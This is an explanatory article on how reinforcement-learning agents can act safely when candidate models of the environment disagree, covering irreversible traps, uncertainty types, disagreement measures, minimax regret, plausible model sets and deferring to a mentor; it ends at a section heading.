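# Acting safely when models of the environment disagree

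## Why can an agent not simply try things and see which model is right?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn from rewards how to act, such as a game-playing program, a robot, or the controller of a power plant. The agent usually does not know how its environment works. It has several models of the environment, and some of them may fit everything it has seen so far but predict different results for its next action. Testing the models by taking that action works in many of the settings theorists have studied, but it fails badly when one of the possible results is permanent.

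*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment made of possibly biased coins, in which each action picks one coin and tosses it. Suppose there are two coins, and heads brings a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 0. The *history* is the record so far, for example "coin 1, heads; coin 1, tails; coin 2, heads". A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action after any history, such as "toss coin 1 until it lands tails, then switch for good". A *candidate environment*, or candidate model, is a full hypothesis about how the world responds. It gives a probability for each next observation and reward after any history and action. In candidate A, coin 1 lands heads with probability 3/4 and coin 2 with probability 1/4. In candidate B, these probabilities are swapped.

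The *value* of a policy in a given environment is the reward it is expected to earn there, with later rewards counting for less. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) writes it as (1 − γ) times the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from now on and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as a reward now. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of 1. The policy "always toss coin 1" has a value of 3/4 in candidate A and 1/4 in candidate B.

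One coin flip doesn't affect the next, but in most environments an action also changes the agent's situation. In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In backgammon, for example, the position, the roll and the move determine the odds of what comes next, regardless of how the pieces got there.

The agent's *prior* is the probability it gives each candidate before any evidence, say one half each. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the observed outcome under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*. One head from coin 1 raises candidate A's probability from 1/2 to 3/4, and a second raises it to 9/10.

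Trying things is therefore the right method with coins. Tossing the worse coin loses half a reward on average and does not affect the next toss. The standard measure of such losses is *regret*, the value lost compared with the best policy for the agent's actual environment. Well-known algorithms for problems like this one keep total regret growing more slowly than the number of steps, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero.

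### One choice that cannot be undone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of how trying things can fail. The agent starts in a state s₁. Each time it takes action a, it stays there and receives a reward of 1. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state s₂ and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is the same except that a and b are swapped. s₂ is a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never recover the lost value.

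Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that could separate the two environments, so it must take action a with the same probability p in both. Over T steps the best policy earns T in either environment. The agent's expected loss is at least (1 − p)T in the first environment, because b ruins it there, and at least pT in the second, because a ruins it there. These lower bounds add up to T, so the expected loss is at least T/2 in one of the environments. This holds however the agent arrives at p, so every algorithm, however much computing power it has, has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments.

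The agent learns with certainty which model is right as soon as it receives its first reward. But if it guessed wrong, it can no longer do what it now knows it should have done.

Hutter (2000) gives an older, similar example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In a pair of environments, the system's first output sends it either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none, and the output that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Hutter's later paper, *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, considers the policy that maximises reward averaged over all candidate environments, weighted by their probabilities.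 If any policy can achieve an average reward that approaches the best possible in every environment of a class, this policy does too. No policy can do so for the heaven and hell pair, so the problem lies in the pair and not in Bayesian reasoning.

A more timid agent could avoid the trap if Kosoy's example had a third action, c, that gave a reward of 1/2 in both environments and left the agent where it was. But an agent that always took c would never learn which environment was real, because both models predict the rewards it sees equally well. Its posterior would stay equal to its prior, and after a million steps it would have received half a million less reward than the best policy in either environment. That is also a failure by the standard of regret, although most people would prefer it to an even chance of losing everything.

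### What becomes of an agent that tries everything

Many learning algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to have low regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without being reset, sets out the arithmetic. If the risk of an irreversible step at time t is εₜ, the chance that the agent is still safe is the product of (1 − εₜ) over all the steps so far. If the risk stays above some fixed positive level, this product goes to zero as the number of steps grows. With a risk of one in a thousand per step, the agent has a 37% chance of still being safe after a thousand steps, and less than one in 20,000 after ten thousand.

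An agent could still have some chance of never falling into a trap if it explored less and less, so that its risks added up to a finite sum and none of them was a certainty. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that an *asymptotically optimal* agent cannot secure that chance this way. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its value eventually approaches the best value available from wherever it then stands.

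The proof by Cohen and colleagues rests on what they call the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose an agent follows some course of action only finitely often, even though the situation that allows it keeps recurring. Then there is another computable environment that matches everything the agent has experienced, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. In that environment the agent repeatedly falls short of the best value, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often. If one of them destroys the agent with at least some fixed probability each time, and the opportunity keeps recurring, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually. Otherwise the opportunity must disappear for good, which they call incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself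 has probably lost most of its other powers too.

The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. It applies only to agents that must succeed in all computable environments, so it doesn't cover an agent with a shorter list of candidates or one that simply maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues work through a case in which one action reliably gives a reward of 1/2 and another might start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. After a failed test at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of 102/103 to the hypothesis that the second action will never give a reward. Another test is then worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for not testing, so the agent stops testing and never finds out whether the hypothesis is true. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could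 fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't jump, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

### The usual ways out

Most theoretical work on learning agents avoids the problem by assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three groups: every error is recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent has outside help.

Recoverability comes in several forms. The simplest is to assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Another is to restart the agent at regular intervals, called episodes. If Kosoy's environments restart every ten steps, the agent loses at most ten rewards in the first episode and plays perfectly from then on. Assuming restarts is reasonable for a video game, but much less so for Kosoy's examples of surgery and an expensive spacecraft, unless a simulation captures everything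 that matters about the real task.

A less obvious form changes how the agent is judged and leaves the environment as it is. Hutter proposed in 2000 to judge each decision from the situation the agent is actually in, so that the fatal choice counts as one error rather than T lost rewards. He thought this was fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly. It may be fairer, but the resulting guarantee is odd. Once the agent is in hell, all actions are equally bad, so whatever it does is optimal, and Plaut and colleagues note that such an agent counts as a success. Asymptotic optimality has the same defect, because an agent can satisfy it while inside a trap.

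An agent with prior knowledge does not have to run the experiment. Some researchers tell the agent exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, while others give it a policy that is always safe and combine this with restarts. In the trap example, this means ruling out one of the two environments or pointing out that action c is harmless. Kosoy argues that assuming such knowledge is less demanding than it looks, because people already have the knowledge needed for any task that a person can do. The hard part is getting it into the agent, since much of it is intuitive and difficult to write down. The knowledge also has to be correct, because an agent that is 99% sure of the wrong environment will still walk into the trap.

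Outside help comes from a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that chooses the action when the agent hands over control. Kosoy proves regret bounds for agents with a mentor, as do Plaut and colleagues, under conditions on the mentor and on how often the agent may ask for help.

No policy does well in both of Kosoy's environments unaided, so these approaches change what the agent faces, what it knows, or what counts as failure. The choice between them therefore depends on the facts of the task. For example, a proof that assumes restarts gives no guarantee for a task that can't be restarted.

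### Ignorance and chance

An agent can be unsure of a result for two different reasons. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, while *aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the environment itself. Lu and colleagues draw the same distinction for agents. A player who does not know the rules of an arcade game has epistemic uncertainty, while the shape of the next piece in Tetris is a matter of chance even for someone who knows the game completely.

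Only epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which candidate is right, makes candidates disagree. Randomness in the world doesn't, because each candidate already includes probabilities for chance events. If every candidate gives heads a probability of one half, they agree perfectly even though the next toss is as unpredictable as it could be. In the trap example, each candidate predicts the result of action a with probability one, but the predictions contradict each other.

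A single averaged forecast can hide this difference, as Wen and colleagues illustrate in *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021). One agent is sure that each toss of a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Another believes there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. But the first agent gives five tails in a row a probability of 1/243, while the second gives it 1/3, so only predictions about several tosses together reveal which agent is unsure of its model.

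The same thing happens with traps. An agent that gives Kosoy's two environments equal probability expects an average reward of 1/2 from always taking action a. It would expect the same average if a fair coin toss decided the reward at each step, but then it could count on about half the maximum in the long run, and advice from somebody who knew the environment would not help. In Kosoy's environments, the agent will get either the maximum reward or none, and such advice would double its expected reward.

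Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the usual way of measuring it. In Young's construction, a hidden fair bit decides the label in one region, but all the data come from a second region, where the labels are plain coin flips. No amount of data from the second region gives any information about the bit, but a single observation from the first region reveals it. What an agent can learn therefore depends on which regions it can observe. The agent that keeps taking action c is in the same position, except that the observation it needs may be the last one it makes, whereas the one in Young's construction is harmless.

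Some researchers doubt that we can rely so heavily on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) find that people use the two terms for several different quantities, and they propose starting from the decision at hand and the losses it could bring. The ambiguity matters less when an agent has an explicit list of candidate models, because it can then see whether the uncertainty lies within the models or between them. But their advice to start from the decision still applies, because much disagreement is harmless. Models may differ over the colour of the next room, or over an action that the agent has no reason to take. In the three-action version of the trap example, they disagree about a and b but agree about c.

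The difficult states are those where every available action is ruinous under some candidate model the agent cannot yet rule out, or where the only safe actions give up most of the reward it could have obtained. How can an agent recognise such a state before it acts, and should it then plan for the worst candidate, weigh the candidates by their probability, look for a test that does no lasting harm, or let a mentor choose?

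## How is disagreement between models measured, and when is it too much?

To recognise a dangerous state before acting, an agent needs to measure how much its candidate models disagree there. Some measures compare everything the models predict, while others compare only predictions about what affects the agent, so disagreement in the same state can be high by one measure and low by another.

### Distances between predictions

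The *total variation distance* between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In the coin example, heads on coin 1 has probability 3/4 under candidate A and 1/4 under candidate B, so their distance for the next toss is 1/2. The distance ranges from 0, when the models assign the same probability to every event, to 1, when some event is certain under one model and impossible under the other.

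Two models may differ little over a single step but more over several, so Cohen and Hutter also define the *k-step variation*, which covers every event involving the next k observations. Candidate A gives a probability of 0.84 to a majority of heads in three tosses of coin 1, while B gives it 0.16, so the distance over three steps is 0.69. Over ten tosses it is 0.90. The distance can't shrink as k grows, because every event in the first three tosses is also an event in the first ten, and it can't exceed 1. It therefore approaches a limit, the total variation over the whole future. For these two candidates the limit is 1, since in the long run three quarters of the tosses land heads under A and one quarter under B.

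A small distance over the whole future is a strong guarantee, because the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most that distance. But a large distance may matter little for decisions. Two coins that land heads with probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501 are also at distance 1, because one could tell them apart from a long enough record of flips, yet a bet on heads is worth almost the same with either coin.

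The distance between the candidates also depends on what the agent does. In Kosoy's trap with the harmless third action c, the distance stays 0 if the agent always takes c, and is 1 on the next step if the agent takes a.

*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how fast evidence would settle the disagreement. It is the average evidence per observation that one model gains over another when the first is true:

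D(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

If candidate A is right about coin 1, heads come up three times in four. Each head triples the odds of A against B, and each tail divides them by three. On average, the evidence for A grows by ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits, per toss, which is about 7.9 bits over ten tosses.

This measure matters in practice because learning programs usually reduce it. They minimise log loss, which is high when the program gave a low probability to what then happened. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that a learned model's average log loss exceeds that of an ideal Bayesian predictor by exactly the KL divergence between their predictions.

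*Pinsker's inequality* uses the KL divergence D, in bits, to bound the total variation distance by √(½ · ln 2 · D). For one toss of coin 1, the bound is 0.52, close to the true distance of 0.5. For ten tosses it is 1.66, which is useless because the distance never exceeds 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares Pinsker's inequality with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which bounds the distance by √(1 − 2^−D) and is tighter when D exceeds about 2.3 bits. For the ten tosses, it gives 0.998.

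Total variation distance puts no general upper bound on KL divergence, as Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012) point out in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls*. Suppose one model gives an explosion a probability of one in a million and another gives it zero. Their total variation distance is one in a million, but the KL divergence from the first to the second is infinite, because a single explosion would refute the second model.

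### From predictions to values

Predictions matter to an agent because they affect its rewards. If values lie between 0 and 1, a policy's values in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance between the futures those environments predict under that policy. But an agent usually knows only how well its models agree one step ahead. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the *simulation lemma*, which turns one-step agreement into a bound on the difference in value.

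Take two MDPs, A and B, with the same rewards, whose predictions of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation whatever the state and action. Fix a policy, and let Δ be the largest gap between its values in A and B over all states. The value of a state is (1 − γ) times the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards cancel, so any gap comes from the average value of the next state. The models may send the agent to different states, which changes this average by at most ε because values lie between 0 and 1. The same state may also have different values in A and B, which changes the average by at most Δ. Therefore

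Δ ≤ γ(ε + Δ), and so Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the values differ by at most 0.099. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99, which is almost uninformative, even though the models' probabilities for any event on the next step differ by at most one percentage point. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that depend on the whole history and to models that also differ in their rewards.

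Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show why the standard proof gives a loose bound. It adds ε to the difference between the models' predictions at every step, even after the total passes 1, the largest difference two probability distributions can have. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which is the probability that the two models' predictions share. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of this overlap, so at least (1 − ε)^t remains after t steps. When the models have equal rewards and values are scaled from 0 to 1, the resulting bound on the difference in value is γε/(1 − γ + γε). For γ = 0.99, this is 0.090 when ε is 0.001 and 0.497 when ε is 0.01.

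Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches this bound, so no smaller bound can hold in general. In A, the agent stays in a state with a reward of 1 forever. In B, it has a chance ε at each step of moving to a second state, where the reward is 0 forever. The worst case for the lemma is therefore a small chance, at every step, of entering a bad state that the agent can't leave. An agent that can't tell a chance of one in a hundred from zero may overestimate the value of staying in the first state by half the full range of possible values.

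The agent also needs to know how much it can lose by acting on the wrong model. If it picks the best policy in B when A is the real environment, it may overrate that policy and underrate the best one, each by up to the value gap, so it loses at most twice the gap. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, add that it loses nothing if the best option leads the next by more than twice the gap. For example, if estimates are accurate to within 0.04, the agent will always rank an option worth 0.6 above one worth 0.5.

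### Disagreement that makes no difference

These bounds limit how much a prediction error can matter, but the actual effect is often far smaller. In *CSE 542*, a university course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson writes the simulation lemma as an exact equation. It shows that a difference between two models' predictions of the next state matters only to the extent that it changes the average value of that state. If the models predict different next states that are equally good, the difference has no effect.

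Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the agent's observations very badly, but gives every policy its correct value. They rank the ways a model can match an environment, with matching whole trajectories the most demanding, then each step, then the value of every policy. Matching only the value of the best policy is too weak, because two environments can share that value and have no good policy in common, as in Kosoy's trap example.

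A model that fits the data better can lead to worse choices. In an example by Lee and colleagues, an agent chooses which of two computer programs to run. The first succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. Each run can also produce ten irrelevant details, each with probability 0.1 for the first program and 0.9 for the second. The agent's model has only one adjustable number per program, which it uses as the probability of success and of each detail. The best fit to all the data is about 0.16 for the first program and 0.85 for the second, so the agent always picks the second program, which lowers its chance of success by 0.5. If the agent fits the same model to successes alone, it picks the first program.

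Averages can also hide the one error that matters. Suwandi describes an agent that makes a series of yes-or-no choices. Every series has a true value of 1/2 except the all-"no" series, whose true value is 1/4. The learned model predicts 3/4 for that series and is right about all the others. With 20 choices, random behaviour produces the all-"no" series about once in a million attempts, so the model's average KL divergence from the truth is less than a millionth of a bit. But a planner that picks the series with the highest predicted value will choose all "no" every time and get 1/4 less than it would from any other series.

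Dann and colleagues therefore measure a model by its largest value gap over all the policies the agent might adopt. This guards against a planner that exploits the model's mistakes. But it is cautious, since it also counts errors about policies that would look bad even if those errors were corrected.

Comparing values can also miss disagreement about harm, because a value combines good and bad outcomes. Suppose candidate A predicts a steady reward of 0.95 from some action. Candidate B predicts a 2% chance that the action immediately destroys the agent, which then gets no reward, and a steady reward of 0.97 otherwise. The value is about 0.95 in both, but the predicted probability of destruction is 0 in A and 0.02 in B. If people care about destruction for reasons the rewards don't capture, the agent should compare these probabilities directly, as some proposed guardrails do.

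Total variation limits this gap too, since it limits the difference in probability for any event, including the harm. But a guarantee that two risk estimates differ by at most 0.01 is little help when the tolerable risk is one in a million. Suwandi makes the related point that a bound on the error of a risk estimate doesn't guarantee that the event won't happen.

### Two river crossings

Whether a disagreement is too much depends on the agent's other options. A delivery robot, for example, has to cross a river. It can take an old bridge straight ahead, take a new bridge a short detour away, or go home. The old bridge is sound in candidate A and rotten in candidate B. Further along the river, the robot can choose between two other old bridges, north and south, or a slow ferry. Only the north bridge is sound in candidate A, and only the south bridge is sound in candidate B. The ferry works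 in both.

| Place | Action | Value in A | Value in B | Largest regret | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One old bridge | New bridge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| One old bridge | Old bridge | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| One old bridge | Go home | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Two old bridges | North bridge | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Two old bridges | South bridge | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
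| Two old bridges | Ferry | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The candidate models disagree as much as possible about what happens on the single old bridge, and they also disagree about which action is best. This disagreement hardly matters, because the robot can take the new bridge and lose at most 0.1, whichever candidate is right.

The candidates disagree just as much about the two old bridges, but without the ferry, the robot might lose everything whichever bridge it chose. If it chose by tossing a coin, its expected value would be 0.5 under either candidate, but it would still end up in the river half the time. The ferry gives the robot a way to avoid that risk, even though the candidates still disagree just as much about the bridges.

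The last two columns of the table correspond to two tests of whether a disagreement is too much. One uses *minimax regret*, which Regan and Boutilier (2012) describe in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. A policy's loss in each candidate is the best value available there minus the policy's value. The chosen policy is the one whose largest loss over the candidates is smallest, and that loss is the minimax regret. If it is 0.1, no other policy could do better by more than 0.1 in any of the candidates. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the criterion, though he did not endorse it. Under the regret test, a disagreement is too much when the minimax regret is above a set limit.

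The other test uses a policy's *worst-case value*, which is its lowest value in any candidate under consideration. The disagreement is too much if every policy's worst-case value is below a set floor.

Suppose the regret limit is 0.2 and the worst-case floor is 0.5. The single bridge passes both tests, with a regret of 0.1 and a worst-case value of 0.8. Two bridges without a ferry fail both. Adding the ferry raises the worst-case value to 0.6, which passes, but the regret test still fails because the robot gives up 0.4 by not knowing which bridge is sound. The ferry is acceptable, but the robot would benefit a lot from learning which bridge is sound.

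The opposite can happen when the robot is already in trouble. If its battery is nearly flat, its best action might be worth 0.2 in A and 0.15 in B. The same action is best in both, so the regret is 0, but the worst-case value is far below the floor because none of the robot's options are good. The regret test measures what the agent could gain by learning which candidate is right, so it is useful for deciding whether to investigate. The worst-case test is better for deciding whether to call someone who has options the agent lacks.

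The two criteria can also favour different actions. If a road is worth 0.5 in both candidates and a tunnel is worth 1.0 in A and 0.4 in B, the road has the better worst case, but the tunnel's maximum regret is only 0.1, against 0.5 for the road. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret because planning for the worst case can perform poorly in most of the possible environments.

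Regan and Boutilier offer some evidence that most disagreement is harmless. Their candidate models had the same transition probabilities but different rewards, and the program could narrow down the rewards by asking a user yes-or-no questions. On 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, one strategy asked about the rewards that most affected the current plan. It brought the minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, while 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained. Another strategy, which always asked about the most uncertain reward, cut the uncertainty to 15.6% of its original size but reduced the regret more slowly.

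### Choices the agent can revise

The table treats each crossing as final. When the agent can change course, it has to compare whole policies, including policies that learn. Always tossing coin 1 has a regret of 1/2 if candidate B is right. An agent that always tosses the coin its posterior favours, and picks at random when the two are tied, will toss the wrong coin only twice, on average, in its entire life. Each wrong toss loses half a reward, so with γ = 0.99 its regret is at most 0.01 in either candidate. In Kosoy's two-action trap, no policy can guarantee a regret below 1/2. Minimax regret therefore distinguishes disagreements where the agent can learn which candidate is right with little loss from those where it can't, whereas the total variation over the whole future is 1 for both the coins and the trap.

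Minimax regret over whole policies is hard to compute. A common shortcut treats the uncertainty at each step as independent, so the environment may behave like A at one step and like B at the next. For the coins, this would allow the better coin to change after every toss, so the agent could never learn anything. Rigter and colleagues show that the shortcut can overstate the regret when the uncertainty is actually related across steps. They propose a compromise in which the environment can switch candidates only every n steps. A larger n gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation.

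### Setting the threshold

Somebody has to choose the regret limit and the worst-case floor, because neither is a property of the models. The choice depends most directly on the stakes. Suwandi considers an agent that hands control to a mentor when the best expected return it can find is no higher than a threshold θ. Returns range from −L, the worst loss, up to 1. If the learned model's predictions are within total variation distance b of an ideal model's for every policy the agent considers, its estimate of the best return is off by at most (L + 1)b. With b = 0.001, the error is at most 0.001 if the worst return is 0, but it can be as much as 0.1 if the worst return is −99. An agent that hands over whenever its own estimate is no higher than θ + (L + 1)b never misses a case in which an agent using the ideal model would have handed over.

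This margin protects the decision to hand over control, but not the choice of action when the agent keeps it. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely candidates, where one action succeeds only in the first and the other only in the second. Both actions are worth 1/2 on average, so neither the ideal agent nor the learned one asks for help. But a tiny error in the learned model can make the learned agent break the tie differently from the ideal agent. It then certainly fails in a candidate where the ideal agent certainly succeeds.

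The threshold for prediction errors should be stricter when distant rewards matter more. Under Lobel and Parr's bound, a one-step disagreement of 0.001 can change a policy's value by at most 0.009 if the discount factor γ is 0.9, by 0.09 if it is 0.99, and by 0.5 if it is 0.999. Kearns and Singh built such a threshold into an algorithm that treats a state as "known" once the agent has tried each action there often enough. The number of tries they prove sufficient grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε requires 16 times as many tries. The number also rises steeply with the horizon and the maximum return. This many tries is practical only where repeating an action does no lasting harm.

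The same applies to the risk of harm. If an agent will make a thousand risky decisions and its total risk must stay below 1%, a limit of one in 100,000 per decision is enough. That limit can be far too strict when the risks share a cause. After the robot has crossed a bridge safely, crossing again may add almost no risk, because the risk came from not knowing whether the bridge was sound.

Finally, the threshold depends on how much value the agent loses by stopping. Suppose the robot can phone someone who knows the bridges, and the call reduces the value by 0.1. At the two old bridges, calling gives it 0.9 under either candidate, compared with 0.6 for the ferry. At the single old bridge, calling gives it 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B, while taking the new bridge without calling gives it 0.9 and 0.8, so calling is never better there, however probable each candidate is. An agent that stopped at every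 disagreement would still make this call, and would rarely get anything done. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example in the middle of an operation or a flight. It is best to treat stopping as another action, with its own value in each candidate.

Both tests also give sensible results only if the list of candidates is sensible. In the single-bridge case, adding a candidate C in which both bridges are rotten and going home is worth 0.9 raises the minimax regret from 0.1 to 0.6 and lowers the best worst-case value from 0.8 to 0.4. The robot then goes home, even if the probability of C is one in a billion, because neither test takes probabilities into account. An agent that uses these tests therefore needs a rule for which candidates to include.

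## Which models stay plausible, and does experience end their disagreement?

No agent can plan for every conceivable model, since every action is fatal in at least one of them. The agent therefore needs a *plausible set* of candidate models that it still takes seriously when it decides. Two rules for choosing this set both rank the candidates by posterior probability but use different cutoffs.

### Two ways to draw the line

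Cohen and Hutter go down the ranking and add candidates until their total probability exceeds a share β of the whole. The other rule includes a candidate if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all candidates ranked above it. This rule comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which used it for an agent that imitates a person. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) adopted it for checking whether an action is safe.

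Suppose candidates X, Y and Z have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

| Candidate | Posterior | Running total | Share of running total | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.000 | in | in | in | in |
| Y | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.082 | in | in | in | in |
| Z | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 | out | in | out | in |

With β = 0.95, X alone is not enough, but X and Y together reach 0.98, so the set contains only those two. With β = 0.99, the set also includes Z. With α = 0.02, Z only just qualifies. A higher β or a lower α makes the set larger and the agent more cautious.

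The rules agree in this example, but they treat improbable candidates differently when there are many of them. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.90 and a hundred others have 0.001 each. The β rule with β = 0.99 includes 91 of the hundred, while the α rule with α = 0.01 includes none, because even the highest-ranked of them makes up only about 0.1% of the running total. The α rule never admits a candidate that the β rule with β = 1 − α would leave out. But the α rule always keeps a candidate whose posterior is at least α, and the β rule always keeps one whose posterior is at least 1 − β, which is enough to keep the true model in the set.

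### Why the true model rarely drops out

The results that follow assume *realizability*, which means that the true environment is among the candidates and has a positive prior. Even then, unlucky observations can lower its probability. If candidate A is right about coin 1, a tail still comes up a quarter of the time and cuts A's probability from 1/2 to 1/4.

The inverse of the true model's probability, however, does not rise on average. Before the toss it is 2. It falls to 4/3 after a head, which has probability 3/4, and rises to 4 after a tail, which has probability 1/4. Its average after the toss is therefore 3/4 × 4/3 + 1/4 × 4 = 2.

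The same calculation works for any list of candidates. Let p(x) be the true probability of an observation x, and let m(x) be the posterior-weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates give x. Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's posterior by p(x)/m(x), so it multiplies the inverse of that posterior by m(x)/p(x). Averaging this second factor over observations weights each x by p(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of m(x), which is at most 1.

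Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the true model's posterior to the price of a share. Since the price doesn't rise on average, holding the share can't make a profit on average. Suppose an investor buys at the start and sells if the price ever reaches 20 times what he paid. If the chance of that were more than 1 in 20, he would profit on average, so the chance must be at most 1 in 20. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, makes this argument precise over an unlimited future. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true model never falls below δ times its prior.

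If the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the floor is 0.005. An agent that sets α just below 0.005, or β at 0.995, has at least a 95% chance of always keeping the true model in its plausible set. With α = 0.02 the guarantee drops to 80%, and with α = 0.05 to 50%. The guarantee holds whatever policy the agent follows.

Bengio and colleagues also show that no higher floor is possible in general. Their example has two candidate models and a first observation that is either 0 or 1. Under the false model, it is certain to be 1, while under the true model, it is 1 with a probability of only δ. Both models predict fair coin flips from then on. With the numbers above, the first observation has a 5% chance of being 1. If it is, the true model's probability falls from 0.1 to about 0.0055 and stays there, because no later observation distinguishes the two.

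The guarantee's weakness is that someone must choose α without knowing which candidate is true or how large its prior is. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that prior, but they have no general method for estimating it. With a million equally likely candidates and δ = 0.05, α would have to be below one in 20 million. Few candidates would then drop out early on, and the agent would find reason for alarm almost everywhere. One remedy is to have the agent watch a mentor act before taking over, then use the resulting posterior as its new prior. How much this helps depends on how quickly evidence eliminates false candidates.

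### How fast a false candidate loses ground

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, each one increases the log odds against a false candidate by the KL divergence on average.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. Odds of 1000 to 1 correspond to 6.9 nats. If the divergence is 0.1 nats per observation, it takes about 69 observations to move from even odds to 1000 to 1 in favour of the true model. If the odds start at 1000 to 1 in favour of the false model, it takes about 138.

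The two candidates for coin 1 differ by an average of 0.55 nats per toss, so the odds between them should pass 1000 to 1 after about 13 tosses. Individual runs vary, and the chance that the odds have passed that threshold after 13 tosses is 58%.

Disagreements about rare dangers take much longer to settle. Suppose an action is perfectly safe, but a false candidate model gives it a one in a million chance of causing an explosion. Each safe trial provides only a millionth of a nat of evidence against that model, so it takes about 6.9 million safe trials for the evidence against it to reach 1000 to 1.

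With many candidates, how quickly observations identify the true model also depends on how the candidates differ. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe two extremes. If half of the candidates confidently predict one outcome and the other half confidently predict another, a single observation nearly doubles the true model's probability, and about ten such observations could pick out one model from a thousand. But if each false candidate departs from the truth at a different step, a hundred observations eliminate only a hundred candidates, and the true model's probability rises from 1/1000 to 1/900.

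When the observations are independent draws and no two candidates make identical predictions, the posterior of the true model approaches 1. An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its actions and on what happened before. False candidates can then remain plausible forever, as in the example with the unlucky first observation. In that example, though, the false candidate does no harm, because it predicts all later observations correctly.

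### Merging of opinions

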